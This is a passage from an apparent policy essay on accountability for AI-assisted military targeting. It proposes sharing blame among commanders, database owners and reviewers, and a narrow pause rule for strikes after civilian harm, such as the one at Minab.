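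Rules could assign blame more fairly by holding commanders responsible for how much time their tempo leaves reviewers, database owners for records left uncorrected, and reviewers only for checks they had the time and information to make. This follows Amoroso and colleagues' call for explicit responsibilities at the design, deployment and operational stages. Officers who place a hold in good faith and record a reason would face no penalty. Complete immunity could encourage frivolous holds, so superiors should look for patterns across many holds instead of punishing a single mistaken one.

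*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of a US rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would make the organisation bear some of the consequences of a wrong strike. But pausing all use of a system could leave troops exposed and give an enemy a reason to stage or exaggerate civilian deaths. A narrower pause would cover only targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, it would have covered fixed sites with old records, and staff could have lifted it for each site once they had checked it.
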